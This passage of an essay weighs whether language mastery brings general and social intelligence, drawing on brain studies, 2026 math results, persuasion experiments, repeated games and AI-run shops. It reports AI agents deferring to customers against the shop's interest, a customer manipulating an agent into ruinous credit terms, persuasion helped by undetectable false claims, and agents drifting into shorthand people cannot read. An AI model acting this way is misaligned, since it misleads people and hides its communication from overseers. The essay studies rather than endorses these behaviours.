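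Brain imaging of healthy people supports the same conclusion. Researchers first locate a person's language network, a set of areas mostly in the left half of the brain, by finding what responds more to sentences than to strings of made-up words. They then find that this network is largely inactive while the person does arithmetic or logic, reads computer code, or thinks about other people's beliefs. Arithmetic, logic and code engage the multiple demand network instead, and thinking about other people's beliefs engages a third network. Fluency and social skill therefore depend on different areas of the human brain, which is a difficulty for Hargadon, who treats them as one ability.

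Language can also remain good when thinking is impaired. Fedorenko and colleagues cite people with Down and Williams syndromes, who have some intellectual disability but close to typical language, though they may have subtle deficits. Other people keep full command of language after brain damage that impairs their reasoning. Mahowald and colleagues describe semantic dementia, a disease in which people can still speak but may no longer know that pumpkins are usually orange, even when tested with pictures.

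Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for thought. Their case that it isn't necessary is stronger than their case that it isn't sufficient, but it applies best to adults. Language might help to build abilities in childhood that later work without it. Deaf children whose hearing parents know no sign language provide a partial test, since some of them spend years with little or no language. They can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, though some kinds of reasoning develop late and the lack of language harms them in many ways. In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull rejects this framing and argues that language creates thoughts, primarily for communicating with oneself. But patients who have lost language can still do logic, which is hard to explain if people need language to think. In *Are formal and functional linguistic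 mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) report a more technical complaint that this research relies too heavily on one kind of brain scan.

Fluency clearly isn't enough for strong reasoning in people, and this evidence bears directly on the claim that fluency is enough for general intelligence. But it does not show that people can be fluent without any general intelligence. An adult with Williams syndrome, for example, may struggle with a simple puzzle and still make friends, learn new routines and deal with an unexpected visitor.

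### Knowing the rules and using them

Mahowald, Fedorenko and colleagues turned this separation into a way of judging language models. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. An English speaker uses it to choose "are" in "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep", even though the nearest noun, "bedroom", is singular. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world. It draws on abilities that are not specific to language: reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation, and understanding other people. For example, a speaker needs knowledge of the world as well as grammar to explain why a 15-year-old can't go to a bar.

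If mastering language means formal competence, the human evidence counts against the claim that it brings thought. If it means functional competence, the claim is true but empty, because functional competence already includes reasoning and knowledge. Fluency lies between the two, since a speaker needs some grasp of the context to give a reply that suits it. Agüera y Arcas needs a causal claim, that a system which learns the forms of language from enough text will also acquire functional competence in the process.

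When Mahowald and colleagues revised their paper in 2024, language models gave only limited support to the idea that mastering language brings the ability to think. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote grammatical sentences that made little sense. Its successor, GPT-3, wrote coherent ones and could add two-digit numbers, but it did badly with three digits. Models could correctly use a construction such as "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" and still have trouble drawing the obvious inference from it. Mahowald and colleagues concluded that models had nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. They thought that learning to predict the next word could produce formal competence but not necessarily functional competence. They observed that developers had begun to rely on more specialized training and on outside tools such as calculators.

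The part of this verdict about reasoning no longer describes current models. The explanation holds up better, because the great improvement in reasoning came after developers turned to more specialized training. A year later, Hanna and colleagues already credited recent gains in reasoning to intensive training after the text-prediction stage. They still saw a clear gap between how easily models learned the forms of language and how much difficulty they had using it.

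### Why people are a poor guide to models

Agüera y Arcas responds to the human evidence by telling Musser that models have no clean separation between linguistic and reasoning abilities. Two abilities that are separate in people can be closely linked in another system. Bats, for example, navigate by listening for echoes, so a deaf bat is in serious trouble in a way that a deaf person crossing a city is not. Language and knowledge might be linked like this in a model. A child learns about objects, places and people by seeing and touching them as well as through language, but a model trained only on text learns whatever it knows about trains or murderers by predicting words.

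Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, offers further evidence for a link. He points out that only AI systems with extensive training in language reason well across many subjects, while systems trained on images, board games or video had no comparable ability. He thinks this is because language is extremely compact. Half a minute of poor-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, while all of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. A written description keeps the facts people care about and drops nearly everything else, so a machine can learn to predict what follows without also predicting every shadow and leaf. In a May 2026 note, he added that models that reason in writing before they answer support his conclusions.

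Rothschild's observation is hard to dispute, but it has another possible explanation. Text is compact, but it also records people's arguments, discoveries and mistakes. Pothos and Widdows stress that writing made worldwide communities of knowledge possible, in which each person relies on what many others have worked out. Models may therefore owe their breadth more to what the text contains than to the form of language. If so, a model trained on as much small talk would be just as fluent but far less capable. Rothschild does not claim that the models he discusses come close to AGI, and he leaves open how far language shapes human thought.

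Researchers can also look for the separation between formal and functional skills inside a model. Hanna and colleagues studied five models on ten simple tasks, five formal and five functional. For each task, they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of internal connections that is enough for the model to perform it, usually no more than 5% of the model's connections. To check a circuit, they left it alone and fed the other connections signals from a different input. If the model behaved as before, they concluded that the circuit was enough for the task.

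The researchers found little overlap between the circuits for formal tasks and those for functional ones, which looks like the human pattern. But the circuits for different formal tasks also barely overlapped with one another, so these models had no single language network like the brain's. When the researchers used one task's circuit to perform another task, though, circuits did better on other tasks of the same kind, formal or functional. Agüera y Arcas is therefore right that models lack the brain's neat division, but they do show some separation. The tasks were also small, and long chains of reasoning in today's leading models may work differently.

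A more decisive experiment would disable part of a model to see whether it could remain articulate while losing the ability to reason, as some patients do. If it could, the two abilities would be separable in machines too. Researchers could also train a model on plenty of well-written text with the mathematics, science and argument removed. If the model became fluent without learning to reason, fluency would not be enough. If it learned to reason anyway, Agüera y Arcas would have much stronger evidence than he has now.

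### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a good test of the claim because it needs long chains of exact reasoning and was among the worst subjects for earlier models. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of research-level problems. It also solved the last problem in the set that no AI system had solved, according to the Chinese technology reporter henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

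The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, independent volunteers certified that the proof is correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They confirmed that the code compiles, that it proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several separately written checkers accept it. Two of those checkers come with a proof that they cannot accept false proofs.

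Alpöge deserves part of the credit. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting toward one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Earlier in the year, Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis when asked to, though Anthropic reports that the attempt produced a new partial result. Other results needed much less guidance. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, whose article Torres (2026) summarizes in *No. 035*, contrasts Alpöge's months of work with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

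After this, nobody can reasonably maintain that a system that began by predicting text can't reason. Brown University's *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* describes language models as sophisticated "calculators" for words, but a model contributed an idea to a proof that mathematicians had sought for over 160 years, which a calculator does not do. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularized the term AGI, told Musser in September that GPT-6 Astra lacked a creative spark and only did faster what he could do himself. The Riemann proof came from a different company's model and a human partner, so it doesn't refute him outright, but it makes a general doubt about models' creativity harder to sustain, at least in mathematics.

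We learn less from the results about whether *fluency* brings reasoning. Alpöge released his proof only as Lean code, with no paper in English. Lean is a language in a sense, but computer code does not activate the human language network. Counting a 17-million-line formal proof as mastery of language means using "language" for far more than the ability to talk well. The models behind these results had also learned from more than text prediction.

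### What each stage of training contributes

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model's abilities to combined work on pre-training (the text-prediction stage), reinforcement learning and alignment. In the form of reinforcement learning that matters most for mathematics, developers give the model many problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, the program rewards the successful attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make similar attempts more likely. Problems written in Lean suit this method because no human has to read the proof. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a new benchmark of 68 significant problems that can be checked this way, all associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and still open in August 2026.

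This sort of reward can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. If every attempt fails, the program has nothing to reward, and a model that started with random weights would almost never find a correct proof. Pre-training makes the model good enough to succeed sometimes. Breadth also seems to come from pre-training, and skill from reward. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned from reward without learning language, and became superhuman only at board games. The original GPT-3 learned from text without the later reward, and could discuss almost anything but had trouble with three-digit sums. The models of 2026 had both kinds of training and have both breadth and skill.

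It is hard to say which stage deserves more credit, partly because a small improvement in reliability can look like a new ability. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the whole proof in about 12% of attempts. If training with reward then raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it succeeds in about 82%. Most of that success rate would come from the reward training, even though text prediction had taught the model how to do every step.

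Researchers could test whether training with rewards adds new abilities by taking a model straight from pre-training and having it attempt the same problem thousands of times. If some attempts were correct, the later training mainly made the model more reliable at something it could already do. If none were, and the fully trained model solved the problem easily, then training with rewards added an ability that pre-training had not. The result may differ between school problems and research problems.

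A defender of Agüera y Arcas could reply that language remains essential at both stages, because the model earns its rewards by reasoning in writing. This is fair, and it fits Rothschild's view of language as a medium for thought. But it makes language what a model reasons with, and GPT-3 showed that a system can have language without yet being able to do much reasoning with it.

If mastering language brought every other ability with it, we might also expect equally fluent models to have similar strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares leading models on an index that combines many tests. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics, a record, but only 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. These gaps are modest, and the two models may differ in size and training data as well as in later training. GPT-6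 Astra's own results vary much more. AGI Society lists 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, compared with 97.6% in mathematics. The tests are not equally hard, so the percentages don't measure its strengths on a common scale. But the same model got all three scores, and its command of language was evidently not enough to bring the other two up to its score in mathematics.

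## How well language models coordinate with others

Hargadon's third premise is that language models are extraordinarily good at social coordination. Fluency alone doesn't establish this, so it needs separate tests. Researchers have had models argue against champion debaters, play games that reward cooperation and run small shops, and the models did far better at some of these than at others.

Hargadon thinks intelligence evolved for navigating relationships, managing coalitions, persuading others, maintaining status and coordinating action. This list combines at least four abilities, all of which a woman would need to organize a street party. She has to know about her neighbors, for instance that two of them cannot stand each other. She has to persuade the man who objects to closing the road. She has to coordinate with everyone else so that they come on the same day and bring different dishes.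 She also has to maintain relationships and keep commitments over time, for instance by returning the tables she borrowed and remembering next summer who lent them. Someone who is good at persuading neighbors may still be bad at keeping commitments to them.

### Knowing about people

Language models know a great deal about how people behave in general. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) found that models could reproduce the overall pattern of people's choices in economic games without needing descriptions of individual people to imitate. The study also used the models to make predictions about games that nobody had yet tried on humans. But knowing how many people in a hundred will cooperate is different from knowing whether a particular person will.

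Psychologists use short stories to test theory of mind, the understanding of individual minds. In a typical story, Sara leaves her keys in a drawer and goes out, and Tom moves them to a bowl. Readers are then asked where Sara will look first. The right answer is the drawer, because she doesn't know Tom moved the keys. If Tom texts her to say where he put them, the right answer becomes the bowl, but a model that has merely read many such stories may still answer "the drawer".

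*Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, summarizes how early results led to a dispute over this weakness. Some researchers reported that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, did well on standard theory-of-mind tasks. Others replied that its success depended on the particular wording. Its successor, GPT-4, then did well even on variants that GPT-3.5 had failed. That answers the objection for those variants, but a critic can always write new ones, and a model may have seen the old ones in training.

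Newer assessments are less favorable than the GPT-4 results. In March 2026 Google DeepMind proposed a framework that divides cognition into ten faculties, including social cognition, and compares models with ordinary people on each. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), the framework places leading models above most people in mathematics and factual memory but below typical people at reading social situations. Huxiu also describes an OpenAI demonstration of GPT-6 Astra, which came out months after the framework. A user who was changing careers wanted a job-search website. The previous model worked for 13 minutes and delivered one, while GPT-6 Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the user was moving to. Noticing what one doesn't know about another person's wishes is part of understanding people, and stories about keys don't test it. But this is a single example,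 chosen by the company that sells the model.

Emotional understanding is harder to measure, because people can feel understood by someone who does not understand them. In an experiment on charitable giving, people rated an AI as more empathetic than professional fundraisers. In related experiments on political views, the AI's ratings for making people feel understood fell by about 7 points out of 100 when researchers made it write short messages at human speed. People may therefore have felt understood partly because the replies were long and fast.

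### Persuading people

Both findings come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments on 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

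The researchers gave the humans considerable help. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For a later round, 43 of them practiced against the AI in two four-hour sessions, using a coaching tool that also showed them what the AI would have written in their place. The table shows how far each group moved people's views compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

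| Human persuaders | Change in views | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI also did better than human persuaders when money was involved. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

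Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. In practice nobody imposes these limits, so the models' persuasion in text is superhuman. The tie is fairer evidence of their insight into people, though, and tying with some of the world's best debaters is still impressive.

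The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. This supports Hargadon's view that a speaker can succeed socially without telling the truth. It also challenges Mercier and Sperber's theory of reasoning, which relies on listeners protecting themselves against bad arguments, although those defenses did not evolve for checking 37 claims from a stranger in 15 minutes.

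The effects had mostly worn off when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on their views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The experiments do not show whether repeated conversations would make the effects last longer or grow.

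Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders and listeners were strangers, and that experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might do better than debaters. Persuasion is also only part of dealing with people. A persuader can succeed without changing its own plans, whereas coordination requires both sides to adjust.

### A coordination game

In a coordination game, each player does better by matching the other's choice, and there is more than one way to match. Suppose Ana and Ben want to have lunch together on each of the next ten days but must each choose a place without consulting the other. Ana prefers the park and Ben prefers the museum. If both go to the park, Ana gets 10 points and Ben gets 7. If both go to the museum, Ben gets 10 and Ana gets 7. If they go to different places, neither gets anything.

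Ana cannot work out where to go from her own preferences alone. If Ben is going to the museum, she should go there too, since 7 points are better than none. "Both at the park" and "both at the museum" are equilibria, meaning that neither player could gain by switching alone. The payoffs don't determine which equilibrium they should expect.

They could also choose at random. If Ana goes to the park with probability *p*, Ben can expect 7*p* points at the park and 10(1 − *p*) at the museum. The two are equal when *p* is 10/17, or about 59%, and by the same reasoning Ben should go to the museum 59% of the time. This is a third equilibrium, but a poor one, because they meet on only 48% of days and average about 4.1 points each, less than the 7 that either could get by always giving way.

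| How they play for ten days | Days they meet | Ana's points | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each always goes to their own favorite | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each chooses at random, as above | about 5 | about 41 | about 41 |
| Both always go to the park | 10 | 100 | 70 |
| They take turns | 10 | 85 | 85 |
| Ben alternates, Ana always goes to the park | 5 | 50 | 35 |

Taking turns produces as many total points as always going to the park and divides them equally. People who play such games repeatedly often start taking turns without discussion. This requires each player to notice what the other is doing and accept the worse place half the time.

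### Models in repeated games

Akata and colleagues used these payoffs, and the last row of the table describes how GPT-4 played. They had five models, the newest from 2023, play 1,224 games of ten rounds each. Each model's score was its winnings as a percentage of the most it could have won if both players had always acted in its favor. GPT-4 scored 99% in games where one outcome is best for everyone, 87% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games, and 80% in the group that includes the lunch game. A player who takes turns in the lunch game can reach only 85%. Because the scoring penalizes fairness in this way, how the models played is more informative than their scores.

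In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate get 8 points each and two who defect get 5 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets nothing. In one ten-round game, GPT-4 played with a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine, finishing with 90 points to the program's 10. If GPT-4 had kept cooperating, it would have scored 72 and the program 82. Defecting gained GPT-4 18 points but lowered the pair's combined score by 54. Such play can be rational when both players know which round is the last, so it is not a mistake, but it shows little skill at cooperating.

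In the lunch game, GPT-4 also lowered its own score. When its partner alternated between the two places, GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred one and got 50 points instead of the 85 it could have had by alternating too. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict its partner's next move, it was right from the fifth round on, or from the third when it predicted as an outside observer of the same game. GPT-4 did not use these predictions to coordinate, so in this model predicting others' behavior and coordinating with them were separate abilities.

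Small changes to the instructions fixed much of this. When GPT-4 was asked to predict its partner's move before making its own, it began taking turns from the fifth round. When it was told that other players sometimes make mistakes, it became more forgiving in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers then had 195 people play against GPT-4. People whose opponent predicted their move before choosing its own coordinated more often and scored higher in the lunch game. They were also more likely to believe they were playing a human. Their scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma were no different from those of the other players.

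Newer models routinely reason before they answer, but evidence suggests that in some games this makes them cooperate less. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado tested models on problems such as the public goods game, in which each player can keep some money or pay it into a pot that grows and is then shared among everyone. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping the money and sharing in what others paid. Reasoning explicitly made each model better at finding its own advantage, and models that did so contributed less and were less willing to punish freeloaders. In repeated play, groups with more of these models earned less.

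Cooperation also does not improve steadily from one model to the next. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared models from several companies and generations. The tests included the lunch game with the labels swapped, to check that models weren't just favoring one label, and a game in which players have to pick the most obvious option without communicating. The models have come to play competitive games in a similarly rational way but still differ in how they cooperate, so a high score in mathematics or programming is a poor guide to how a model will behave as a partner.

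The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Fontana and colleagues in which three older models played the Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 rounds and cooperated at least as much as a typical person. But willingness to cooperate is not enough for coordination. For example, two friends who want to have lunch together will miss each other if each goes to the other's favorite place to be considerate.

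Coordination also depends on the partner, and people treat machines differently from other people. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) ran a large online experiment in which ChatGPT sometimes made the decisions for a player's human partner. When it did, players were less fair and trusting, and cooperated and coordinated less. So even a model that plays perfectly may achieve less with people than a person would, at least until people get used to it.

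### Conventions among models

Groups of models can settle on shared conventions without a leader. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) created groups of 24 agents, all copies of the same model. In each interaction, two randomly selected agents each chose a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five interactions but was not told that it belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using a single name by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

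Some names became the convention much more often than others, even where individual agents had shown no preference at the start. The bias arose from the agents' interactions. The researchers could also overturn a settled convention by adding enough agents that always used a different name, just as a committed minority can change a convention among people.

This is real coordination, but it requires little. Every name was equally good for everyone, so no agent ever had to accept its second choice, as Ana and Ben must. In the simplest version, with two names, agents almost always kept a name that had just worked and dropped one that had failed. A much older mathematical model, whose agents have no language, only a memory of past rounds, predicts nearly the same path to agreement. Forming a convention is weak evidence of intelligence if agents that simple can do it.

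Copies of the same model also coordinate more easily than strangers do, since they tend to interpret things alike. Huxiu reports that when one engineering team had GPT-6 Astra direct a group of subordinate agents and limited the length of their messages, the model began to write in fragments without spaces or normal grammar. This code is efficient for the agents, but people working with them would need it translated.

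### Running a shop

Relationships and commitments last for weeks or years, so a ten-round game can't capture them. The startup Andon Labs tests AI agents by having them run small businesses. In its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company wrote that its vending agents handled small tasks well but planned poorly and regularly put pleasing customers ahead of making money. None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff often stepped in. One customer told an agent to include scores for "trust" and "business" in every message. The agent became preoccupied with the scores while offering him store credit on terms that were terrible for the shop.

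Anthropic, which ran one such shop with Andon Labs, later switched to newer models, gave the agent better tools and added AI colleagues. The agent then became much better at dealing with customers who acted in good faith. This qualification matters because shopkeepers also have to deal with customers who act in bad faith.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco under an AI manager called Luna. SFist (2026) reports that Luna had a $100,000 limit and instructions to make a profit, and that it got the shop ready for opening day but failed to schedule any staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes employees greeting customers and restocking the shelves while Luna handles hiring, prices and suppliers. According to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without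 human input, and refers broken tools and strategic doubts to a human board.

The staff's accounts are a useful check on Luna's. One employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he'd ever had, partly because his boss was "a damn near non-entity". Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that Luna wanted no price tags in the shop, so customers would have had to phone it for every price. The staff ignored the order and put up prices. After four months Luna still had no permit for the awning and sign, and an employee thought a human manager would have got one long before. But the same employee was pleasantly surprised that Luna had made room for local artists and traders, and it negotiates terms with them.

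Luna also had trouble keeping to its own rules. It dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), it had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and had to be reminded. The dismissal seems reasonable, but employees can hardly rely on a policy that their manager doesn't remember.

The shop has lost money. Schäfer reports that it took in about $25,000 in its first four months, slightly less than the $26,000 it spent on AI computing alone, and had just under $62,000 of the budget left. Huxiu instead reports a loss of $62,000, and adds that rent went unpaid and that Luna approved leave too readily.

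A Stockholm café run by Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini, has had similar problems. Fortune (2026) reports that the café's lead agent can recruit a barista from start to finish, including the telephone interviews. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona also arranged electricity, wholesalers and a permit for outdoor seating. But it ordered too much bread on some days and none in time on others, along with 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. It also bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*), and the baristas began displaying its stranger purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. In November the café was still making fewer than ten sales on most days, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

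The losses alone prove little, because many new cafés run by people also fail and Andon Labs did not run a second shop under a human manager for comparison. The founders also did not expect the San Francisco shop to be lucrative. The pattern of mistakes is more informative. Both agents were good at short dealings, such as an interview or a supplier's contract, but poor at anything that depended on what they had done weeks earlier. An Andon Labs employee blames Mona's context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. When an old order drops out of the window, Mona can no longer take that order into account.

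### Whether coordination requires a stake

Hargadon says that models lack human emotions, motivations and "coalitional drives", the urges that make people care who is on their side. This may be a bigger problem for his argument than he acknowledges, because his own list of what intelligence was for includes maintaining status and managing coalitions. An agent with no status to lose and no side of its own can advise someone on both, but it isn't doing them in the sense that our ancestors did.

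Much coordination can be done without a stake in the outcome. A divorce mediator is useful partly because she gains nothing from either outcome, and a model could have the same advantage. But having no stake doesn't guarantee fairness. GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred place in the lunch game, even though the points were worthless to it.

Having something to lose matters most for promises and threats. Suppose a potter spends a month making bowls because a shop has promised to buy them. She can rely on a human shopkeeper partly because he would lose her business, his reputation and perhaps a lawsuit if he broke his word. Luna would lose nothing that it cares about, but the potter can still rely on its promise if Andon Labs has to pay when the promise is broken. People already deal with agents who commit someone else's money. A department store's buyer, for example, can make credible promises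 because the store is liable for them.

That solution works for obligations that a contract can state, but less well for friendship and loyalty, where people want to know that the other person would sacrifice something for them. If people cooperate less when ChatGPT decides for their partner, it may be because they don't expect a machine to feel let down or return a favor.

Forgetting is a simpler explanation for most of Luna's and Mona's failures than having no stake in the outcome. An owner with her savings in the café would worry more about the bread, but worrying would not help her if she forgot every order after a few days. Researchers could test which explanation is right by giving an agent a reliable record of its past decisions. If it then kept its commitments, memory was the problem, but if it still neglected them, a lack of motivation would be a better explanation.

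### Which abilities reach the human level

Models are clearly above the human level in only one of the four abilities, persuasion, and the evidence for this comes only from typed conversations between strangers. Their knowledge of people in general is probably at or above the human level. They are less reliable about a particular person in a particular situation, where DeepMind's comparison put them below typical people.

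Coordination is harder to judge. The clearest failures were in 2023 models, and a one-line instruction fixed many of them, so current models may well match people in simple games. But nobody has shown that they are better than people at finding terms that suit parties with conflicting aims, as Hargadon's word "superintelligence" would require. The agents that have run real businesses are worse than an ordinary competent manager at keeping commitments over weeks.

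Hargadon's third premise is therefore true of persuasion and unproven or false of the other abilities on his list. He could narrow his definition of intelligence to persuasion, but organizing a street party requires the other abilities too.

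## General intelligence as human testing measures it

Across a large group, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, though someone who can organize a street party may still be hopeless at chess. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this tendency in 1904 and attributed it to "general intelligence", which is the oldest technical meaning of the phrase. In this sense, a good command of language is a sign of general intelligence in people. But this depends on how abilities happen to go together in humans, and machines need not follow the same pattern.

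### One factor behind many tests

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if one score is no help in predicting the other. Spearman found positive correlations between tests that seemed to have little in common. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that researchers have since found the same pattern across many sets of tests, populations and cultures. Spearman explained it with a single hidden factor, *g*:

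*score on a test = loading × g + a part specific to that test*

Scores and *g* are both in standard deviations from the average, so 0 is average and +1 is higher than about 84% of people. A test's loading is its correlation with *g*.

Suppose vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, shape puzzles 0.7 and mental arithmetic 0.6. Maria's *g* is +1, so the model predicts scores of +0.8, +0.7 and +0.6. If she scores +1.3 in vocabulary, the extra 0.5 is specific to that test, perhaps because she reads a lot. The model assumes that these specific parts are unrelated, so two tests correlate only because both depend on *g*, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

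| Pair of tests | Loadings multiplied | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and shape puzzles | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Vocabulary and mental arithmetic | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Shape puzzles and mental arithmetic | 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.42 |

Nobody can observe *g* directly, so psychologists use the correlations between tests to estimate each test's loading, which is its correlation with *g*. For example, if vocabulary correlates 0.56 and 0.48 with two other tests, and those two correlate 0.42 with each other, the loading of vocabulary is the square root of 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42, or 0.8. Almost any three positively correlated tests yield loadings this way, so three tests can't show whether the single-factor model is right. With four tests, four loadings have to account for six correlations, and the model fails if they can't.

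In practice, the single weighted total of test scores that best captures the differences between people, called *g*, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores. Krakauer reports that *g* also predicts education, job performance and health, and that two quite different sets of tests yield nearly the same *g*, with a correlation above 0.95.

These facts don't show that *g* is a single thing in the mind that causes the scores. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that tests would also correlate if each drew on many small mental processes and shared some of them. If there were ten equally important, independent processes and each test used six, any two tests would share at least two, so their scores would correlate by at least 2/6, or about 0.33, without any general ability. A more recent theory holds that abilities help one another grow. For example, a good memory makes it easier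 to learn words, and knowing more words makes it easier to learn from books. On either view, *g* summarizes test scores without causing them, much as a price index summarizes prices.

### The hierarchy of abilities

Some abilities, such as vocabulary and reading comprehension, correlate more strongly than *g* alone would predict, so psychologists added levels of more specific abilities below *g*. Most now use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which has *g* at the top, broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, writes that nearly all major IQ tests now follow this theory.

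*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from a 2009 review by the psychologist Kevin McGrew. They include fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), acquired knowledge, short-term memory, reading and writing, and processing speed. The list also includes smell and touch, but not dealing with other people.

### Why vocabulary is a good sign in people

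Vocabulary is one of the best single indicators of *g*, with a loading of roughly 0.8 in widely used adult intelligence tests. A vocabulary test covers only the meanings of words, but people learn most of the words they know without being taught them. A reader who meets "frugal" in a novel has to work out its meaning from what the character does and then remember it. Two people can read the same novels and come away with very different vocabularies, so the test partly measures years of reasoning and learning.

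Being able to talk is much less informative, because nearly all adults can do it. When a colleague's conversation impresses us, we are responding to her choice of words, her knowledge and how quickly she understands.

Given vocabulary's loading of 0.8 on *g*, a person whose vocabulary is two standard deviations above average has an expected *g* 1.6 standard deviations above average (0.8 × 2). That loading comes from measurements of people, who have similar brains and meet a limited number of words in a lifetime. A language model doesn't have a human brain, and it has trained on far more text than anyone could read, so its large vocabulary may reflect exposure more than skill at working out meanings.

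People who can repeat a long list of digits backward also tend to do well on other tests. A one-line computer program can reverse a million digits, but we can't infer from this that it can solve puzzles. Even people can lose one ability and keep another, as when a stroke takes away someone's language but leaves their reasoning intact. Language models may still have general intelligence, but their other abilities need to be tested separately.

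### Social and emotional intelligence

The idea that social skill is a separate kind of intelligence is about a century old. In a 1920 article, *Intelligence and Its Uses*, the psychologist Edward Thorndike distinguished abstract, mechanical and social intelligence. He defined social intelligence as the ability to understand and manage people, or "to act wisely in human relations". He observed that the best mechanic in a factory may fail as a foreman. He also thought social intelligence would be hard to test, because the test-taker would need real people to respond to and time to adapt to them.

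The first tests used written questions despite this advice. In 1937 Saul Stein and Thorndike's son Robert reviewed the best-known one and concluded that it mostly measured skill with words. For decades, psychologists had trouble showing that social intelligence differed from the abilities they already tested.

Newer tests use photographs or recordings and have had more success. *Eyes and IQ* (Baker, Peterson and colleagues, 2014) combined many studies of a test in which people judge what someone is feeling from a picture of just their eyes. Scores correlated with intelligence at only 0.24. Schlegel and colleagues (2020) combined even more studies of how well people recognize emotions and found a correlation of 0.19. Squaring these correlations shows that intelligence accounts for about 6% of the variation in the first case and 4% in the second, while *g* accounts for 64% of the variation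 in vocabulary.

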